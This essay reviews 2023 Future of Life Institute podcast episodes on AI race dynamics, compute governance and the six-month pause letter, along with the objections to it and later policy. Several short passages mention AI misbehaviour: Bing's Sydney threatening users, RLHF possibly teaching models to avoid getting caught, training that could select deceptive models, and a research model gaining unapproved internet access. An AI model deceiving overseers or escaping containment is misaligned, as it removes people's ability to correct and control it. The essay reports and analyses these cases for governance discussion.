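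A payoff table shows the trap. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. Each cell lists Anna's payoff first, then Beth's.

| | Beth uses no filter | Beth uses a filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna uses no filter** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna uses a filter** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Beth uses no filter, Anna gets 4 by using one and 3 by not. If Beth does use one, Anna gets 2 by using one too and 1 by not. Anna is better off with a filter either way, and so is Beth, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each without filters. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

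Boeree and Docker also spent about five minutes on scientific citations, which have the same structure. Universities and funders judge researchers partly by how often others cite them. A researcher can raise the count by splitting one result into several papers or trading citations with friends. Once everyone does this, the counts are higher but no one is ahead, and the counts become a worse measure of who does good work. On Clearer Thinking later that year, Boeree gave the example of countries that spend heavily on weapons because they assume their enemies are doing the same, which leaves less for their citizens.

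The table also applies to AI companies if "test thoroughly" replaces "no filter" and "release early" replaces "filter". A company that tests for an extra six months may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Boeree made this case in a 2023 TED talk. According to the summary in *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, she said the AI race risks sacrificing safety for capability, but that past treaties show competitors can escape such traps.

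Whether AI companies are in this trap depends on what their leaders believe. Suppose they think rushing could kill everyone, including them, and the payoff for being the only one to rush falls from 4 to 2. A company then does best to be careful if its rivals are careful (3 against 2), and to rush only if they rush (2 against 1). Companies would need assurance that their rivals will be careful more than they would need the threat of punishment, and good evidence of danger could be enough to slow them all down. If they think the danger is small or distant, the original table applies and someone has to enforce an agreement. Leahy's hope of coordinating a handful of laboratories is much more plausible if their leaders believe that rushing could kill them.

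### GPT-4, a day after its release

Boeree's second episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Poker, GPT-4, and the Future of AI* (2023), came out on 23 March. She and Docker recorded it around 15 March, since she says during the episode that the GPT-4 demonstration was "literally yesterday".

They started with poker. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four strong professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Boeree said poker players had expected to be safe for another decade because their game was ten billion times more complex than Go. By the usual counts Go is the larger game, but poker is hard in a different way because players cannot see each other's cards. She pointed out that a program can bluff without reading faces or feeling nerves. Bluffing is part of the mathematics of the game, so a program that plays well will deceive its opponents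 when that helps it win. She expected this ability to carry over to some real negotiations.

GPT-4 was OpenAI's successor to the models behind ChatGPT. It accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI did not disclose its size. The company reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model scored around the bottom 10%. Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam, and that GPT-4's true percentile was considerably lower.

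In the demonstration, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, photographed a rough handwritten plan for a joke website, and GPT-4 wrote working code for it. Boeree called it "literal magic". Any web developer could have made the site in minutes, but it was new for one general model to read the handwriting, work out what the buttons were for and write the program. Most users could not try this until OpenAI added image input to ChatGPT that autumn.

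Boeree had been warning about AI for years, but AGI had always felt abstract to her, and even a ten-year forecast had seemed too short. She told Docker that in the last few months it had felt like a real possibility for the first time, and that she now thought it would come in her lifetime if it came at all. She admitted that she hadn't used the models much, so her change of mind rested largely on a demonstration that OpenAI had chosen. Such a demonstration is a poor measure of a model's reliability, but she was right that the improvement would continue.

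She also thought GPT-4 must contain "some kind of very alien world model", because it moved so easily between contexts. Like Baumann, she was unsure whether such a system could suffer. She said please and thank you to it for that reason, and because she thought people who get used to abusing something humanlike may go on to abuse humans. Docker thought most people would find it too unpleasant to treat a humanlike program badly. Boeree disagreed, but still put alignment work first, even at the risk of hurting a sentient AI.

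### The charge against OpenAI

Docker asked whether an arms race explained why companies were releasing models early. "Almost entirely", Boeree said. She had some sympathy for the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft, who had investors to satisfy, but said they were "choosing to trap themselves in that game". She accused them of keeping the money, fame and admiration if things went well while passing the risks on to humanity and the rest of life on Earth. She called this one of the most reprehensible things anyone could do.

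The charge is too strong if taken literally, since users benefit from the products and a global catastrophe would also harm OpenAI's staff. But a company can still take too much risk if it receives a larger share of the gains than of the losses, as a firm of a few hundred people deciding for eight billion surely does.

Boeree said that OpenAI talked about safety but kept releasing models earlier and earlier, whereas DeepMind had so far impressed her. OpenAI's record on GPT-4 is mixed. It said it had spent six months making the model safer before launch, but Microsoft had already put a version in its Bing search engine in February, where it called itself Sydney and threatened some users. The contrast with DeepMind did not last. DeepMind's owner, Google, opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public two days before the episode came out, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in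 April. Boeree's own theory predicts that a careful company under commercial pressure will not stay careful for long.

Docker then took OpenAI's side for the sake of argument. He said the company was improving its models gradually and learning from its mistakes, and he asked how GPT-4's text could be dangerous when a person could have typed the same thing into a Word document.

Boeree began by saying that a criminal could use a model to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, on a large scale. The messages would be better written than most human ones, and the model could tailor each one to its victim using text about that person. OpenAI might prevent this on its own service, but Meta had just lost control of its LLaMA model, whose weights (another word for parameters) had leaked onto the forum 4chan. Docker explained that a leak matters because training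 such a model costs millions of dollars, but running it is cheap. The smallest LLaMA had about 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit easily on a laptop. In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of the next version.

She also worried about people losing skills. Writing forces people to work out what they think, and she expected that ability to weaken if machines wrote the difficult emails and summarised the difficult texts. Her evidence was that she had become worse at finding her way around cities since she started using Google Maps. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT tested something closer to her claim by having 54 people write essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing and had trouble quoting their essays afterwards. The study was small and cannot show whether the effect lasts.

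Boeree's last and vaguest answer was that nobody understood the models, so they might do damage that no one had predicted or could reverse. A more direct answer is that text includes computer code and commands, which machines can carry out. On the day the episode came out, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. Software connected to a model can act on its output immediately, whereas a person with a Word document has to decide whether to act on each sentence.

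### Heim on compute, data and algorithms

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to forecast the pace of AI from hardware, whereas Boeree's fears about it came from a demonstration. The Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad* (2023) came out on 30 March. The triad, which 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* calls "classic", consists of the three main inputs to an AI system. *Data* are the examples it learns from, *algorithms* are the methods it learns by, and *compute* is the amount of calculation. Compute is the easiest to measure because it depends on physical chips.

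For a large language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

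An Nvidia A100, a standard data-centre chip in early 2023, might perform about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. One A100 would take 80 years to do this job, and a thousand would take about a month.

Few companies can make such chips. A firm such as Nvidia designs them, and a factory then uses light to print the design onto silicon in dozens of layers. According to Big Think's *The most important piece of technology in your lifetime*, the Dutch company ASML makes machines used for almost every high-end chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of advanced processors. This concentration makes the supply of compute fairly easy to track and perhaps possible to control, which was the subject of Heim's second episode, a week later.

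The "three eras" in the episode's outline come from a 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who estimated the training compute of more than a hundred notable AI systems.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 2010 | about 20 months | 1.5 times |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | about 6 months | 4 times |
| Very large models, from late 2015 | about 10 months | 2.3 times |

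In the first era, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved. After that, it grew faster because developers also spent more money and used more chips at once. The third era began when companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute, and growth from that higher level looked slower. The apparent slowdown was based on few models and has not held up. In 2024 Sevilla and Edu Roldán, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is some 1,600 times GPT-3's total, an increase of about 4.4 times a year over five years.

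Hardware supply was strained by late 2026. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of the available memory-chip capacity. The simple formula, which counts parameters and training tokens, has also become less complete. It leaves out much of the compute behind models such as o1, which use a lot while answering and generate many attempted answers during reinforcement learning.

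Docker and Heim spent about five minutes on whether data will run out. The question had become urgent because Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. They recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. By their rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a 50-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so it increases tenfold when compute increases 100-fold.

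Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, including Heim, predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. In 2024 Villalobos and a partly different team raised their estimate of the supply to about 300 trillion tokens of public human text and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a training budget of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would require about 40 trillion tokens. If compute keeps growing by a factor of 4.4 a year, the number of tokens required would roughly double each year and equal the whole supply in about 2028.

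So the limit is close, but it had not stopped progress by December 2026. Laboratories now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, which requires no new human text because a computer can check the answers. They also train on filtered text written by other models. Both methods use compute to make up for missing data and work best where answers are easy to check. The shortage may still matter in subjects where only people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

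## The pause letter and the podcast's later response to it

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Reuters reported the call on 29 March, the day before Heim's first episode came out. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key companies. If they could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

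FLI's main reason for seeking a pause was "an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, whether they should automate even the fulfilling jobs, and whether they should develop minds that might replace humans and risk losing control of civilisation. It did not think "unelected tech leaders" should decide these questions. OpenAI had written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might have to limit the growth of their compute. FLI quoted this statement and wrote "That point is now" in support of an immediate pause.

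During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outsiders auditing compliance. The rules had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI cited the OECD's AI principles as a precedent in a footnote, but these only rule out unreasonable safety risks, which is a much weaker standard. Nobody in 2023 knew how to prove a large neural network safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so anyone who took the condition literally would have had to pause for far longer than six months.

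FLI did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. It wanted researchers to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, and it wanted governments and developers to set up:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to identify synthetic media and trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
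- legal liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

### A week between the date and the news

The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that FLI discussed the idea on a call on 21 March. He said that a few more weeks would have produced a better letter, but that FLI preferred speed. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded Mila, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

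No episode title or description from January to March 2023 mentions the letter. Twelve of the thirteen episodes came out before news of the letter, and Boeree recorded hers about a week before the call for a pause. Heim's episode came out a day after the news, but he presumably recorded it earlier too.

FLI had circulated the letter under embargo, but someone shared it on social media too soon. Pranksters added false names, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to deny signing it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), FLI's newsletter of 31 March, reported over 30,000 signatures. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us* soon gave a figure of more than 50,000, but FLI's own count in August 2026 was 31,810. The higher figure probably included names FLI had not yet checked.

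The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Leahy, one of the quarter's guests, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and with the heads of several AI nonprofits. Other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

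Most of the letter's ideas had already come up on the podcast, though there is no sign that FLI took them from its guests. Boeree's argument about the race is the closest match. FLI thought the laboratories would like to pause but feared their competitors, and that a joint public promise would relieve the pressure. Leahy had also wanted the few leading laboratories to stop, but he distrusted governments, which were FLI's fallback. The letter also called for tracking compute, which is Heim's subject, and for making models interpretable, which is Nanda's. Baumann's main concern is missing, since FLI mentioned "nonhuman minds" only as a threat to people, not as beings that people might mistreat.

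FLI also cited Ekins's experiment as evidence of the danger, but its newsletter misreported the result. Akhil wrote that the program had generated over 40,000 "pathogens", including VX, which is a chemical, not a pathogen. The experiment is also poor support for the pause, because Ekins's software was far smaller than GPT-4 and a ban on training runs larger than GPT-4's would not have affected it.

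### Heim and Leahy in April

A pause needs some way to check who is training what. The podcast discussed this on 6 April, in the Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023). According to its outline, the episode spends about nine minutes on monitoring compute, six on restricting it and seven on subsidising it. Monitoring means finding out who has large numbers of chips and what they run on them. Governments can restrict compute by controlling chip sales, as the United States had done with exports to China since October 2022. They can also subsidise compute for work they want more of, such as safety research.

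Heim was cautiously hopeful about enforcement when he spoke to 80,000 Hours that June. He called it an "open question" whether anyone could stop people from gathering enough chips, but was encouraged that a large training run needs more than 1,000 of them for a couple of months. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for an A100 chip, that would take one chip about 5,000 years, or 25,000 chips about two and a half months, and a company would struggle to hide that many.

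Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and watching more people as algorithms improved. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the requirement for a model like GPT-4 to an eighth, or roughly 600 chip-years.

Leahy returned on 13 April for the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). After a quarter of an hour on GPT-4, he discussed cognitive emulation, Conjecture's main research project, which he summarised a week later in *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*. A cognitive emulation would be a system of many parts, some of them neural networks, that solves problems by steps a person could follow. Its user would get an explanation of why it reached its answer and why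 to trust it. The project suited a pause because it did not require ever larger models.

Docker asked on 20 April whether a pause might stop safety research along with everything else, leaving the world no better prepared when the pause ended. Leahy said he would be extremely surprised. He said a moratorium above GPT-4 was "the easiest thing to implement" and to monitor, and would affect a tiny fraction of AI research. Even that was politically very hard, he said, and he could not see how a government would get from there to banning people from doing mathematics on a whiteboard.

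Docker's stronger objection was that researchers might be able to learn how to align models only by working with real ones, so stopping the models would stop the learning. Leahy replied that the earlier theorists had been "three people in the basement" with no funding and had still clarified a lot. He did not count the RLHF used since then as progress because, as he had said in January, nobody can tell what it teaches a model. A model that gets a thumbs down for threatening a user might learn only to avoid getting caught. Leahy compared RLHF to hiding a password file two folders deep, which stops some attackers but is not real security.

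Leahy wanted an alignment method that would never let today's weaker models say what their developer forbids. Docker pointed out that computer security fails all the time and society survives. Leahy answered that society survives because the hacked systems are not capable of destroying it. That is a good reason to demand more of a superhuman system that actively searches for holes, but a weaker reason to dismiss partial improvements, which could still gain time or make early systems useful for safety work.

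Docker also asked when an AI would publish a good scientific paper. Leahy said that once a system could do real science, "it's too late", and that little time would be left if nobody had aligned it. By late 2026, AI systems were proving important open theorems and no catastrophe had followed, so either Leahy meant a higher threshold or the danger comes more slowly than he thought.

### Tallinn on "summon and tame"

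Tallinn gave the fullest defence of the letter on FLI's podcast. The interview was by Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution, around 12 April, and FLI rereleased it on 6 July as its *Special*. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture, and he attended Anthropic's board meetings as an observer. He said he invested in such companies to have a voice in them, not to make money.

Tallinn thought AI methods had become steadily harder to understand. In the 1980s, programmers interviewed experts and wrote down their rules. Later, people labelled examples for a network to learn from. Developers now gave a network huge amounts of text and left it to work out the rest. He called this "summon and tame", because a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars to summon a mind it cannot control, looks at what it has got, and then tries to tame it. He thought this worked as long as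 the mind was weak.

This explains why FLI wanted to pause *training* and not just releases. RLHF and most safety tests came after the main training run, which Tallinn considered the dangerous step. Training also selects a model by its behaviour, so it could produce the kind of deceptive system that Nanda hoped to detect. However, a model with no access to the outside world can do little during training, whatever its motives, so the argument depends on developers failing to contain it.

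Tallinn put the risk of a life-ending disaster at between 1% and 50% for each tenfold increase in training compute. As a single figure he used the geometric mean, √(0.01 × 0.5), or about 7%. He thought five or six more such increases were possible, after which humanity would more likely be dead than alive. The 7% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the chance of surviving six increases would be 0.93⁶, or about 65%. The risk per increase would have to be about 11% before death became more likely than survival. The ends of his range give a total risk over six increases of 6% or 98%, so the estimate mostly shows how uncertain he was.

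Humanity's survival since then is little evidence against him. Grok 4, released in 2025, used roughly 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 1.4 tenfold increases. Even if each tenfold increase carried a 7% risk, the chance of surviving that much growth was about 90%.

Labenz asked what six months would achieve. Tallinn's main answer was "confidence that we can pause". The six-month limit had gone in and out of the drafts, and it was kept because if companies refused an indefinite pause, people could excuse them by saying they would have accepted a short one. Refusing six months would remove that excuse. Labenz added a point from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought that people who expect to need coordination later should start building it now, even on a small scale.

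Tallinn also wanted to create common knowledge. Many people in the laboratories were privately worried, and a public list would let each of them know that the others were too. He expected six months of living with GPT-4 to teach people something. Researchers could work through Nanda's published list of 200 open problems in interpretability, and companies could develop tests to run repeatedly during training instead of waiting to see what it produced.

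Labenz pressed Tallinn on what would make him comfortable ending the pause. Tallinn said the acceptable risk was not zero, since a comet could also end the world, but he named no level of risk and no test that a laboratory would have to pass. This gap in the proposal gave companies reason to suspect that a six-month pause would become indefinite.

He did have a plan for enforcement, modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. He compared training a frontier model to enriching uranium, because both are expensive, visible and possible in only a few places, and copying a finished model to smuggling the enriched material. He therefore argued that governments should intervene at the training stage. He guessed that about a dozen organisations would be able to train a successor to GPT-4 within two years. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, so the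 number of organisations that would have to agree did grow quickly.

### The objections

Some critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong things. The first work cited in the letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter on 31 March. They argued that the harms were already happening and came from companies that exploited workers, took people's data and spread biased synthetic text. They said talk of "powerful digital minds" advertised the products and drew attention away from the people responsible. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media.

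FLI replied in its FAQs that people can work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and action by US regulators against misleading claims about AI. Its policy list overlaps with what the four critics wanted, especially on labelling and liability. But the critics were right about the letter's main demand, since a pause on larger models does nothing for people already harmed by existing ones.

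Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and whose writing had first drawn Tallinn to the subject, objected that the letter asked for too little. He published an article in *TIME* titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" (cited in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*). Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take decades, so six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium without exceptions for governments, a falling limit on training compute, and countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Tallinn largely shared his fears but thought a short pause was the way to find out whether a longer one was possible.

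Sam Altman said at an MIT event in April that the letter lacked "technical nuance" about where to pause. He also said that an early draft had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. FLI replied to the first complaint that compute is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It gave no number, and Altman's criticism on this point is fair. But OpenAI had refused to say how much compute GPT-4 took, so nobody outside the company could have set the threshold correctly.

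The hardest objection was that others would not stop. Mati supported more coordination but thought a pause by only some laboratories would probably have done harm. FLI replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and Tallinn thought China was not yet racing as hard as the American companies were racing each other. Both answers work for a single short pause but not for the longer one that the safety conditions required, and FLI admitted that its policy proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

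FLI's favourite precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA after pausing certain experiments. The pause lasted about seven months and succeeded, but most of those scientists were academics who depended on public grants, whereas the AI companies had investors and products to protect. Tallinn declined to discuss a leaked plan for Anthropic to raise about $5 billion for larger models, but said the leak, if accurate, was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed".

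### From a six-month pause to pacing

Tallinn had given the letter a double-digit chance of leading to a pause, but no major laboratory paused in 2023 because of it. OpenAI was not training GPT-5 that spring, but that was because of its own schedule. Google announced on 10 May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk had incorporated xAI, a new AI company, weeks before he signed the letter, and launched it publicly in July.

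Governments did adopt measures similar to parts of the policy list. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act put extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. FLI was one of many groups pressing for such rules, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

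FLI's next big appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, set conditions instead of a time limit. Dated 22 September 2025 and released a month later, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, four times as many as the pause letter. Its conditions are at least a rough answer to Labenz's question about when to stop waiting. The ban is harder to enforce than a compute limit, because nobody can be sure in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence.

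In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible, whereas FLI in 2023 had asked for one to start immediately.

A leading laboratory did later pause, but in response to its own accident. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed with no live internet access for frontier training and with its strongest models continually testing the containment. The pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI's rivals did not join it. Still, it provides a little of the confidence Tallinn wanted, and the accident supports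 his worry about what can happen before release.

Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), although he opposes a general pause. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block dangerous training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

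The waiting period comes at the point Tallinn feared most in 2023, when he told Labenz that people should not hand over AI development to AI. It is shorter than the pause FLI asked for, but it would recur with each large advance. A law would also bind the competitors that every laboratory cited as its reason for not stopping.
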